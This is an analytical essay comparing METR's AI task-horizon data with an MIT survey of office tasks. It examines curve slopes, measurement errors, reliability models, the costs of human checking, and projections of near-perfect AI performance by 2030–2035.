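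METR's data also show a roughly parallel shift, in which the curve moves to the right and keeps about the same slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, treats the parallel shift as one of three puzzles that a theory of task horizons should explain.

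To measure the pace of improvement, Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation to frontier models only. With *T* in minutes and *R* in years since January 2023, the result is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.438 - 0.308 \log_{10} T + 0.411 R$$

Frontier models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates on tasks of other lengths rose at a similar pace, between 7.9 and 10 percentage points a year.

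### Why the doubling time misleads on a flat curve

The same equation implies that task horizons in the survey double every 2.7 months. METR's doubling time since 2024 is at least as long, so by this measure horizons seem to be growing faster in the survey than in METR's data.

But when the curve is flat, doubling the horizon takes a much smaller gain in success rate. At a slope of −0.31, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.09, so a model that succeeds half the time needs to gain just over 2 percentage points to double its 50% horizon. At a slope of −2, it needs to gain about 15. A doubling time of 2.7 months gives 4.4 doublings a year, which add up to a gain of about 10 points, so the survey's very short doubling time and its modest yearly gains describe the same rate of progress.

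The horizons also mean little when the fitted curve is nearly flat, because a small change in success rate then corresponds to a very large change in task length. The curve fitted to all 41 models crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at about 3 seconds. These horizons differ by a factor of over 100,000, while METR's 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. The survey contains no tasks as short as 3 seconds, so the 80% figure doesn't show that a typical model from 2024 could be trusted only with tasks that short.

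Mertens and colleagues point out the problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Even so, they write that progress is "even faster" at higher standards of quality. That is true of the doubling time, which is 2.7 months for minimally sufficient answers and 1.6 months for superior ones. But halving the failure rate takes 2.2–2.8 years for minimally sufficient answers and 3.2–4.5 years for superior ones, so by this measure superior work is improving most slowly.

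### Putting METR's slope on the same scale

Mertens and colleagues compare their −0.27 with a slope of −1.08, which they got by re-estimating the curve from METR's data. Before using the −1.08, it's worth checking the base of the logarithm and whether the curve combines different models. A slope of −1.08 per *doubling* would be more than three times as steep as −1.08 per tenfold increase. A curve fitted to many models at once is usually flatter than the curve for any one of them.

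Kwa and colleagues plotted the average success rate of all their models against task duration and found a line that falls by 0.07 per step. Each step must be a doubling of duration, because the average fell from above 90% on tasks of a few seconds to about 7% on eight-hour tasks. The average success rate therefore falls by about 23 percentage points when duration grows tenfold. A slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase gives a similar drop, up to 27 points in the middle of the curve and less toward the ends. If the slope were −1.08 per doubling, the drop in the middle would be several times too large. The −1.08 is therefore on the same scale as the −0.27, and it appears to be a pooled figure.

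Pooling models with different horizons makes success appear to fall much less steeply than it does for each model. If two models both have a slope of −2, but one has a horizon of one minute and the other 100 minutes, they succeed on 50% and 98% of one-minute tasks, an average of 74%. On hundred-minute tasks, their average is 26%. A curve through these two averages has a slope of −1.05, about half as steep as either model's own. METR's original models had horizons from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, so pooling them has a similar effect.

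The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon gives the slope for that model alone. The log-odds of success fall by 1.386 from the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon four to six times as long as the 80% horizon implies a slope between −2.3 and −1.8 per tenfold increase in task length.

Pooling hardly affects the MIT figure, because the models in the survey are much closer together. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each model and found that, with few exceptions, these were no steeper than the pooled curve. The slopes for single models are therefore about −2 and −0.3, which differ by a factor of roughly six or seven, rather than the factor of four given in the paper.

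METR's estimate of the slope is less certain than its estimates of the horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post critical of the method, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four. Few tasks are this long, so the steepness of the fitted curve depends on a handful of them.

Newer models may also have flatter curves. The two published horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a slope of about −1.35. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another forum post, discusses whether models' slopes will become as gentle as that of the people METR timed, who also fail more often on longer tasks. Its author says in the comments that this has basically happened with Claude 4.5, but that the trend in the slope is too noisy to extrapolate by itself.

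The biggest challenge to the slope of −2 comes from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which claims that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that the post's "marginal" approach to these horizons is correct and that he had used it himself. In statistics, a marginal success rate is normally an average over everything that varies at a given duration, including task difficulty. If the 50% horizons are right, the 80% horizons would have to be ten times shorter, because making them ten times longer would put them above the 50% horizons. The gap between the two would then grow from fivefold to fiftyfold, and the slope would be about −0.8, which is still more than twice as steep as the survey's but much closer to it than −2.

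### How long one task takes to go from 20% to 80%

The practical meaning of these slopes is easiest to see by following one task over time. The log-odds have to rise by 2.77 for the success rate to go from 20% to 80%, so the time in years is 2.77 divided by δ. The survey estimates δ directly. For METR's data it follows from the slope and the doubling time:

$$\delta = \frac{|\beta| \times \log_{10} 2}{\text{doubling time in years}}$$

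The times in the table are calculated from the published figures, and neither research group has presented them as forecasts.

| Source of the slope | Slope | Doubling time | δ per year | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, frontier models | −0.31 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 6.7 |
| METR, typical single model | −2 | 3.6 months | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| METR, typical single model | −2 | 7 months | 1.0 | 2.7 |
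| METR, Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.35 | 3.6 months | 1.35 | 2.1 |
| METR, all models pooled | −1.08 | 3.6 months | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| METR, all models pooled | −1.08 | 7 months | 0.56 | 5.0 |

The share of acceptable drafts of the analyst's report will take almost seven years to rise from one in five to four in five if the report behaves like the tasks in the MIT survey, and between one and a half and five years if it behaves like METR's tasks. The five-year figure is unlikely because it combines the long-run doubling time, which is probably out of date, with a pooled slope that is flatter than a typical model's curve. Using the recent doubling time and single-model slopes gives about one and a half to two years.

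The dispute over the 80% horizons could add to this. With a slope of −0.8, the report's estimate would be about three and a half years if horizons double at the recent rate and six and a half if they double at the older rate. The latter is nearly the MIT figure.

If a crashing wave means going from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding within a year, none of these figures quite amounts to one. Even with a slope of −2 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the success rate takes almost three years to rise from 5% to 95%. For it to rise that much in one year at the same slope, horizons would have to double about every five weeks. METR's data do show a wave, in that AI succeeds at shorter tasks before longer ones, but the rise takes a few years for tasks of any particular length.

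### Why the two slopes differ

The tasks in METR's suite that take only a few seconds explain very little of the gap. They could make METR's curve look steeper, because recent models almost never fail on them and the survey has nothing comparable. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only went from −1.08 to −0.99. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, between 2 and 30 minutes, doesn't explain the gap either, since about 90% of the survey's tasks are longer than that.

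#### Errors in the reported durations

If the raters misjudged how long tasks take, some tasks recorded as long are really short and vice versa, which makes task duration seem to affect success less than it does.

Mertens and colleagues simulated how much random error in their survey's durations would be needed to flatten an assumed true slope of −1.08 to −0.27. Half of the estimates would have to be too high or too low by more than a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

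But the simulation starts from the reported durations as if they were exact and adds error on top. If the estimates are inaccurate, their spread already includes the error, and the true durations must be closer together than the reported ones. This makes a big difference. The middle 80% of reported durations cover a factor of 50. Working backward from that spread, a typical error of about 2.4 times is enough to turn −1.08 into −0.27. (This is a new calculation, which assumes that the durations and the errors both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

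An error of 2.4 times is plausible. When Kwa and colleagues had people attempt four programming tasks that annotators had judged to take less than 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. In another test, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so even accurate raters could give very different estimates depending on whose time they were estimating.

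Errors in duration could explain everything, though, only if the true durations of the middle 80% of tasks lay within a factor of about seven. That range seems too narrow for a survey that includes both restaurant bills and nine-month training programs. A typical error of a factor of two is more plausible, and would mean the true slope is about −0.5.

#### Open-ended tasks

Mertens and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in kind. METR's tasks are mostly technical and have a definite right answer, such as finding a subtle bug. Many office tasks can be done well in several ways, so a small mistake may not matter.

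The survey's results allow a partial test of whether technical subject matter makes curves steep. If it did, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations should be close to METR's, but it is −0.29, hardly different from the average for all occupations. The field therefore can't explain the difference from METR's slope. The difference would have to come from the form of the tasks or from how people judge the results, which are the same for every occupation in the survey.

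One such feature is that the scenarios are self-contained. Kwa and colleagues scored METR's tasks for "messiness", which includes changing conditions and mistakes that can't be undone. Models did worse on messier tasks than their length alone would predict, and longer tasks tended to be messier. Messiness may therefore explain part of METR's slope, and a scenario that supplies all the facts in 150 words leaves most of it out. The 700-word limit on answers probably made the scenarios' slope steeper, because it should have hurt the models most on long tasks.

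#### Errors in the ratings

Using raters' opinions instead of software to judge answers could also flatten the curve. *Rising Tides*, a blog post written with AI assistance about an earlier version of the paper, suggests that raters might have been tired or generous when they judged answers to long tasks, which would hide failures where they are most common. The post offers no evidence of this, but a rater who can check three restaurant bills in a minute or two can't really tell whether a nine-month training program would work.

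Random rating errors are enough to have this effect, even without bias. Suppose a model really succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 58% of ten-hour tasks, which is a slope of −1.08. If raters misjudge one in five answers, good and bad alike, they will accept 68% of the answers to the one-hour tasks (80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones) and about 55% of the answers to the ten-hour tasks. The measured slope is then −0.57, about half the true one.

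Wrong verdicts on whether a task succeeded pull every success rate toward 50%, because they can only turn a success into a failure or a failure into a success. The highest and lowest rates move the most. Mertens and colleagues mention noise in their measure of success but say it is unlikely to bias the estimates materially. This would be right for an ordinary regression on a continuous score, where random errors in the outcome average out, but it isn't right for a yes-or-no outcome.

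The next table, calculated for this report, combines both kinds of error and shows the true slope that would lead the survey to measure −0.27.

| Wrong verdicts | Durations exact | Durations typically off by 1.5 times | Durations typically off by 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| 10% | −0.35 | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| 20% | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.89 |

In the bottom right corner, two moderate errors bring the slope most of the way to METR's pooled −1.08, but not near −2.

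The share of wrong verdicts is hard to estimate because almost every answer had only one rater, with about five ratings per case for five answers. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the error rate could be at most about 20%. At that rate, even a perfect model would score only 80%, and the fitted curve for frontier models reaches 80% on tasks of a few minutes.

METR's experience suggests a lower number. When it had contractors grade solutions to programming problems by hand, their grades had a correlation of only 50–60%, according to Kwa and colleagues. The people who maintained the code reached about 90%. For yes-or-no verdicts, a correlation of 50–60% would mean that each grader is wrong about 11–14% of the time. The survey's raters may have been less consistent, because they were judging much more varied work and had to rate it by imagining a manager's reaction.

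The attention checks provide some evidence about whether careless ratings flattened the curve. If they did, the slope should be flatter among people who failed one check than among those who passed all four, but the two slopes are practically the same (−0.272 and −0.267). However, the release-date trend is lower among those who failed a check (0.34 instead of 0.41 a year), which is what random errors would produce. Attentive people can also disagree about what a manager would accept, and attention checks don't detect that.

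Errors in duration distort the slope but don't affect δ, since the researchers know when each model came out. If these errors were the whole explanation, short and long tasks would be further apart than the survey suggests, but the analyst's report would still take almost seven years to go from 20% to 80%. Errors in the ratings also make δ look too small. If 12% of the verdicts were wrong, the true time would be about five years, and if 20% were wrong, it would be a little under four.

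The true slope for the survey's tasks is probably somewhat steeper than −0.27, perhaps around −0.5, and models are likely improving on them faster than the raw figures indicate. Measurement errors of a plausible size can't easily explain the whole difference between −0.27 and −2. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the tasks the two groups gave the models.

### What a flat average can hide

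A success-duration curve averages over many tasks of the same length, so it can hide large differences between them. In METR's data, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon.

The MIT survey can't show whether office tasks behave the same way, because each model answered a given case only once. A rise in the average from 60% to 70% could mean that models became a little more reliable on every task, or that they went from always failing to always succeeding on a tenth of the tasks and didn't change on the rest. The curve would be equally flat and rise equally smoothly in both cases, but in the second, people who do one of those tasks for a living would see models go from failing at it to succeeding within a single generation of models.

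Mertens and colleagues checked whether some job families improved much more than others, and found that most improved by similar amounts. However, most families contain hundreds of tasks, so sudden changes in individual tasks would mostly average out. The survey gives good reason to doubt that AI will take over short text-based tasks first and long ones later. It provides much less evidence about how suddenly AI will take over a particular task, and the seven years are an average for tasks of a given length rather than a prediction for the analyst's report.

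Repeated trials could settle whether success on a single task rises gradually or jumps from one year's models to the next, and show how often raters disagree. Several models from successive years would each attempt the same few hundred office tasks ten times, and two or three people would rate every answer.

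## What near-perfect performance requires

At an 80% success rate, one in five drafts of the analyst's report is still bad. Whether her firm can ever send out the drafts without reading them depends on progress above 80%. Both research groups have little data in that range, where curves that fit their results equally well begin to diverge.

### Near-perfect by what standard

Suppose the firm sends out one report every working day, about 250 a year. At a 95% success rate, about a dozen a year are bad. At 99%, two or three a year are bad, and at 99.9%, one is bad every four years. A firm would staff its review desk quite differently for each of these rates, even though people might describe any of them as "almost always" succeeding.

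People fail too, so 100% may be the wrong standard. METR mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between 0.5% and 1%, so a model that succeeded on 99.9% of such tasks would beat a person. People do much worse on long tasks. The professionals METR timed succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and on a little over 20% of those that take twelve hours, going by the chart in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. But they were new to the work and had weak incentives to finish, so someone who has written the same report for six years surely fails less often.

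*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes measuring models against the people in METR's data instead of against a fixed success rate. A model's horizon is then the task duration at which its success-rate curve crosses the human one. For GPT-5 this is 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 it is the 444 billion minutes of the title, or more than 800,000 years, because the two curves are almost parallel. The figure isn't meant literally. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point would drop to 36 minutes. Comparing models with people makes sense, but METR's human data are too weak to support it.

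Raters in the MIT survey scored only answers written by AI models, so nobody knows what score an experienced worker would have received from them. The models' average of 60% would be fairly close to human performance if human answers had passed 75% of the time, but far below it if they had passed 95% of the time.

The survey's stricter standard doesn't fill this gap. A rating of 8 means that a rater considers an answer as good as an average worker's, but some of that worker's own answers would get a 6 or a 7. A model that earned an 8 nearly every time would be more consistent than the people it replaced. Mertens and colleagues project near-perfect performance at this level for 2035, which may be a higher standard than employers set for their staff.

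### How errors compound

The best-known argument that high reliability will come slowly is that errors compound. Mertens and colleagues trace it to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and to work by Dziri and colleagues, both from 2023. LeCun's version concerns the small pieces of text that a language model produces one after another. If each piece has a probability *e* of leading the answer irreversibly astray, an answer of *n* pieces comes out right with probability

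$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied a similar idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. In place of steps he used minutes of human working time, and he assumed that an agent has the same chance of ruining the task in each of them, however far it has already got. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. A model with a half-life of eight hours has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, the success rate on a task of duration *T* is

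$$p = 2^{-T/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. Taking logarithms gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, because when failures are rare, a task a tenth as long fails about a tenth as often.

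Ord checks the first of these ratios against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the data are too noisy to distinguish this from the measured 15. The formula fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. The Decoder reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, for which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. In the comments on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a METR researcher gives a later figure of 42 minutes for what is probably the same model, which is still less than half the prediction.

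Gaps this wide mean that the model failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than it would at a constant failure rate. METR tested how much the short tasks matter by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons dropped from about ten to about four, close to the ratio of three that Ord's constant failure rate implies.

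A large part of the misfit for the newest models may come from occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial. These failures matter most to someone who needs 99% reliability. A model that fails 2% of five-minute tasks won't reach 99% on a day-long report, however long its 50% horizon is.

### Whether agents repair their mistakes

The main objection to the compounding argument is that most mistakes aren't fatal. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, correcting nine in ten of those mistakes raises its chance of getting through 100 steps with no uncorrected mistakes from 37% to 90%.

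That defeats the most pessimistic version of the argument, but success still decays exponentially, only ten times more slowly. The shape of the curve changes if the risk of a fatal mistake falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) looked for this in METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines last:

$$p = e^{-(T/\lambda)^k}$$

Here λ sets the time scale, and *k* describes how the risk changes during the task. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on.

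Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for the people METR timed. He takes this as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go instead of accumulating errors, and that people do this better. Larger models had lower failure rates throughout, but their *k* was no closer to the human one. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the result held for every model.

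The falling risk is weaker evidence of repair. METR's data record whether an agent completed a task but not when it went wrong, so Hamilton had to infer the risk at each point by comparing short tasks with long ones. A footnote in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* explains how such a comparison can mislead. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. An agent that never repairs anything will fail on 27% of one-hour tasks. But between eight-hour and nine-hour tasks, its success rate has a relative drop of only about 4.5%, because by then nearly all its successes are on easy tasks. The risk appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

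METR's tasks do vary this much. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that some are as hard for AI as typical tasks more than twenty times as long. Agents clearly fix some of their errors, for example when debugging a program, but we can't tell from METR's success rates how much this contributes. Someone could find out from logs of individual runs by counting the mistakes and how many the agent reversed.

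Whatever the cause, a *k* below 1 makes high reliability harder to reach, because failures are concentrated early in a task and so affect short tasks as well as long ones. The table applies three curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and shows the longest task it could do at each success rate.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate (half-life) | METR's logistic curve, slope −2 | Weibull curve, *k* = 0.6 |
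|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 95% | 53 min | 24 min | 9 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 4 min | 37 s |
| 99.9% | 1 min | 15 s | less than 1 s |

The curves' horizons differ by a factor of two at 80% success and by a factor of 17 at 99%. Hamilton compared the last two curves on 14 models and each fitted better for seven, so the data hardly help in choosing between them. Ord estimates that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

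### What each tenfold cut in failures costs

Raising the success rate from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, means cutting the failure rate tenfold. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, the failure rate on a given task roughly halves each time the horizon doubles. A tenfold cut therefore takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, doublings. That is 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. Under the other two curves, each tenfold cut takes more doublings.

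| Curve | Doublings per tenfold cut | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| METR's logistic curve, slope −2 | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| Weibull curve, *k* = 0.6 | 5.5 | 20 months | 39 months |

In the MIT survey, the log-odds of success on any given task rise by 0.411 a year. A tenfold cut in the odds of failure adds 2.30 to the log-odds, so it takes 2.30 / 0.411 = 5.6 years. At the survey's short doubling time, the horizon doubles about 25 times in that period, whereas the same cut takes 3.3 doublings in Ord's original model.

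Suppose a model now gets the analyst's report right half the time. With a constant failure rate and a doubling time of 3.6 months, its success rate reaches 99% in less than two years. On the Weibull curve, this takes about three years, or six at the older doubling time. On the MIT curve, it takes eleven years, and reaching 99.9% takes almost six more.

The MIT figure probably understates the pace of improvement, because rating errors hide part of the yearly gain. If 12% of the ratings were wrong, a tenfold cut in the failure rate would take a little over four years. That is still more than twice as long as any curve fitted to METR's data implies at the recent doubling time.

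These figures all assume that whatever has reduced failures so far will also work on the last few. Mertens and colleagues warn that other curves could give very different dates for near-perfect success rates. The one alternative they tried gave similar projections, but it belongs to the same family as the Weibull curve and also rises all the way to 100%. Some failures may have nothing to do with a task's length, such as when the model misreads an instruction. METR tried a version of its own curve that levels off at 99.5%, a ceiling loosely based on research on human reliability. With that ceiling, the success rate would never reach 99.9%, however short the task or long the model's horizon. This version predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard curve.

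### Why tests say little about rare failures

Marcus considers reliability the key problem with generative AI, and he objects that a chart of 50% horizons doesn't address it "at all". He adds that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR agrees that this data is missing, and explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which it is hard to get reliable human times. METR still expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak, because the two horizons aren't independent measurements and neither measures performance at success rates as high as 95% or 99%.

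To tell a model that succeeds on 99% of tasks from one that succeeds on 95%, with at least a 95% chance of being right in either case, a tester needs about 180 independent tasks and should credit the model with 99% only if it fails four or fewer. Telling 99.9% from 99% with the same confidence takes about 630 tasks. A tester would need that many tasks at each task length, but METR's whole suite has 228, ranging in length from a second to more than a day.

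METR estimates that measuring near-perfect performance would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of durations. Without that diversity, the suite might lack the kind of task that the model fails in actual use. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to determine whether the logistic or the Weibull curve is right where failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000.

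Faulty tasks are as big an obstacle to measuring near-perfect performance as small numbers of tasks. If a bug makes 2% of the tasks in a suite impossible, a perfect model scores 98%, and METR notes that every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero. The share of broken or wrongly scored tasks has to be far below 1%, which few benchmarks achieve. Raters who reject good answers also limit scores in the MIT survey, so measured progress there will stall even as the answers improve.

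Researchers haven't settled even the 80% horizon. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* separates a task of typical difficulty for its length from one picked at random. At this level, the expected success rate is lower for the random task, because hard tasks pull the average down by more than easy ones raise it. For what is probably Claude Opus 4.5, the post's method gives about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 for a random one, while METR's figure is 42. The post's claim of a tenfold error relied on METR's figure being for typical tasks. Two METR researchers replied that their method is closer to measuring random tasks, and the post's author conceded that the description was wrong. One of the researchers also got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's from a similar model of his own, so the claim is much weaker than it looks. But if careful analysts can get anywhere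 from 5 minutes to about an hour and a half for a random task at 80%, a published 99% horizon would mean very little.

### When checking can replace reliability

An employer cares about the failures that go undetected, and a person who checks the work can catch most of them. Suppose the analyst's time costs $60 an hour, the report takes her eight hours to write, for a total of $480, and a bad report costs the firm $10,000 if it reaches a client. If she finds that a draft is bad, she writes the report from scratch. The table leaves out the cost of running the model and assumes the analyst never makes a mistake when checking or writing.

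| Model's success rate | Cost per report, unchecked | With a 20-minute check | With a 4-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5,000 | $260 | $480 |
| 80% | $2,000 | $116 | $336 |
| 95% | $500 | $44 | $264 |
| 99% | $100 | $25 | $245 |
| 99.9% | $10 | $20 | $240 |

If a check takes twenty minutes, the model is worth using at any success rate above about 4%. Raising the success rate from 50% to 95% saves $216 a report, while raising it from 95% to 99% saves only another $19. The firm gains from dropping the check only when the success rate passes 99.8%, and then by at most $20 a report.

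If checking a report takes as long as writing it, because every figure has to be traced to its source, the model saves nothing until the firm can skip the check. Sending drafts out unread is cheaper than having the analyst write them only if the model gets more than 95% of them right, or more than 98% if a bad report costs $25,000. METR similarly says that some tasks aren't worth automating below 98% reliability, referring to tasks where failures are costly and results are hard to verify.

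Real checkers miss some errors, but if the analyst catches four bad drafts in five, a model with a 95% success rate still gives the firm's clients good reports 99% of the time. Raising the model's own success rate from 95% to 99% would take four years on the MIT curve, and between 8 and 16 months with a constant failure rate. However, METR expects the remaining failures to become more complex as models improve, so each would take more human work to fix. Halving the number of failures would then reduce that work by less than half, and the analyst might also catch a smaller share of them.

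When a computer can check the work, as with code that has to pass a set of tests, the firm can run the model again after a failure. If attempts were independent, a model with a 50% success rate would produce at least one good result in seven tries 99% of the time. But retries can't help with tasks that a model always fails. For GPT-5 these were about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, so no number of retries would have raised its success rate there much above two-thirds.

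## The forecast for 2030 and 2035, premise by premise

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 frontier models will give minimally sufficient answers on 88–97% of attempts at most of the text-based tasks in their survey. The projected rates are 85–96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for better answers than that. They say models could reach near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035. These projections assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, so the researchers call them an upper bound, meaning a particularly fast scenario.

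The forecast gives no number for "near-perfect" in 2035. If the log-odds of success keep rising by about 0.41 a year, the success rate would rise from 85–96% in 2030 to roughly 98–99.5% in 2035. At those rates, a firm that sends out 250 reports a year would still send out one to five bad ones annually.

### Reproducing the projection

The projection comes from the equation for frontier models, in which the log-odds rise by δ = 0.411 a year (with a standard error of 0.020) and fall by 0.308 when a task gets ten times longer. The survey's median task takes a person 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, and the logarithm of 165 is 2.22. For April 2024, which is 1.25 years after the equation's starting date, the log-odds are

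$$0.438 - 0.308 \times 2.22 + 0.411 \times 1.25 = 0.27$$

This is a success rate of just under 57%, and the paper gives 56.6%. A success rate of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.60, so the log-odds for the median task must rise by 4.33. At 0.411 a year, that takes ten and a half years, until the autumn of 2034. The other dates in the table are new calculations, made in the same way from the published coefficients.

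| Task | Success rate, spring 2024 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67% | late 2027 | autumn 2029 | autumn 2033 | spring 2039 |
| 2.75 hours (median) | 57% | late 2028 | autumn 2030 | autumn 2034 | spring 2040 |
| 8 hours (the analyst's report) | 53% | spring 2029 | early 2031 | early 2035 | autumn 2040 |
| 5 days | 44% | early 2030 | early 2032 | early 2036 | summer 2041 |

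Excluding the shortest and longest 1%, the survey's tasks take from six minutes to five days. For the spring of 2030, the equation gives 96% for six-minute tasks and 90% for five-day tasks. The published range is slightly wider because Mertens and colleagues draw a 90% confidence band around each curve. The band uses only the standard error of δ, which adds or subtracts about 0.20 from the log-odds over six years. Its upper edge is 97% for six-minute tasks, and its lower edge is 88% for five-day tasks. "By 2030" therefore seems to mean the spring of that year, and most of the published range reflects the difference between short and long tasks rather than uncertainty about how fast AI will improve.

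In the paper's first version, which appeared in April 2026, Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates of 80–95% by 2029 at minimally sufficient quality. They had about 17,000 ratings then and have almost 61,000 now. The forecast date has moved to 2030, but the new equation gives about 84–95% for the spring of 2029, so the forecast has become slightly more optimistic. The main change is in the starting level. For tasks of three to four hours, the estimated success rate in the spring of 2024 rose from about 50% to about 56%, equal to seven months of progress at the estimated pace. The pace changed less, with failure rates now halving every 2.2–2.8 years instead of every 2.4–3.2.

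### The shape of the curve near 100%

Nearly all the survey's tasks had fitted success rates between 44% and 67% in 2024, a range where a straight line would fit about as well as a logistic curve. The choice of a logistic curve matters much more above 95%, where the researchers have almost no data, because it implies that the odds of failure keep shrinking by the same percentage every year. Nguyen and Fithian found that a more flexible curve predicted results on METR's tests better than the logistic one did.

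Mertens and colleagues reply that they repeated the projection with a *complementary log-log* curve and got similar numbers. This curve, a relative of the Weibull curve, makes log(−log *p*) a straight line instead of the log-odds. One can check how similar the numbers are by choosing the complementary log-log curve that agrees with the logistic one on the median task in spring 2024 and again five quarters later. (This is a rough check, since a proper comparison would refit the curve to all the ratings.)

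The two curves then give 94% and 92% for the spring of 2030. The complementary log-log curve reaches 90% about half a year later than the logistic curve, 99% almost two years later (in 2036), and 99.9% more than three years later. So the check supports the forecast for 2030, but the date for 99% depends noticeably on which of two reasonable curves we use.

Both curves also assume that success can reach 100%. Raters who reject good answers would cap the measured rate, but the analyst's employer could ignore that limit. Tasks that no model can do from the information it gets would impose a real one. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-5 check that every case was complete and could be done in text, which should have removed most such tasks.

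### Whether the slope stays the same

The equation gives short and long tasks the same yearly gain in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the slope change with the release date. The slope flattened by 0.027 a year (standard error 0.031), so it may not have changed.

The forecast hardly depends on whether the slope flattens. With the estimated flattening, six-minute tasks reach 95% and five-day tasks 92% in the spring of 2030, compared with 96% and 90% without it. The 90% confidence interval also includes steepening by 0.024 a year, which would put the longest tasks at about 88%.

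Larger models in the survey were mainly better at short tasks, so if AI companies came to rely more on size, performance on long tasks could fall behind and the slope could get steeper. But newer models of all kinds have so far gained about equally at every length, and companies have a strong incentive to train their models on long tasks, so this is the least worrying of the forecast's premises.

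### Five quarters of models

Mertens and colleagues measure the pace of progress from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and the newest models they study came out in August 2025. Projecting to the spring of 2030 extends this trend by almost four times its own length, and projecting to 2035 by more than seven times.

The narrow confidence bands overstate how precisely such a short record can determine the trend. The standard error of δ accounts for each person rating five answers, but not for chance in which models were released when. With 31,596 ratings of frontier models, the error from the ratings is small, but there are far fewer models than ratings, and one unusually good or bad model near the end of the period could change the slope of the trend line.

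Mertens and colleagues can reply that separate fits for each quarter give similar results, as does a stricter definition of "frontier". With all 41 models included, δ is 0.382 instead of 0.411, which would delay 99% on the median task by less than a year. These checks make it unlikely that the trend *within* the period is badly wrong, but they don't show whether the period was typical.

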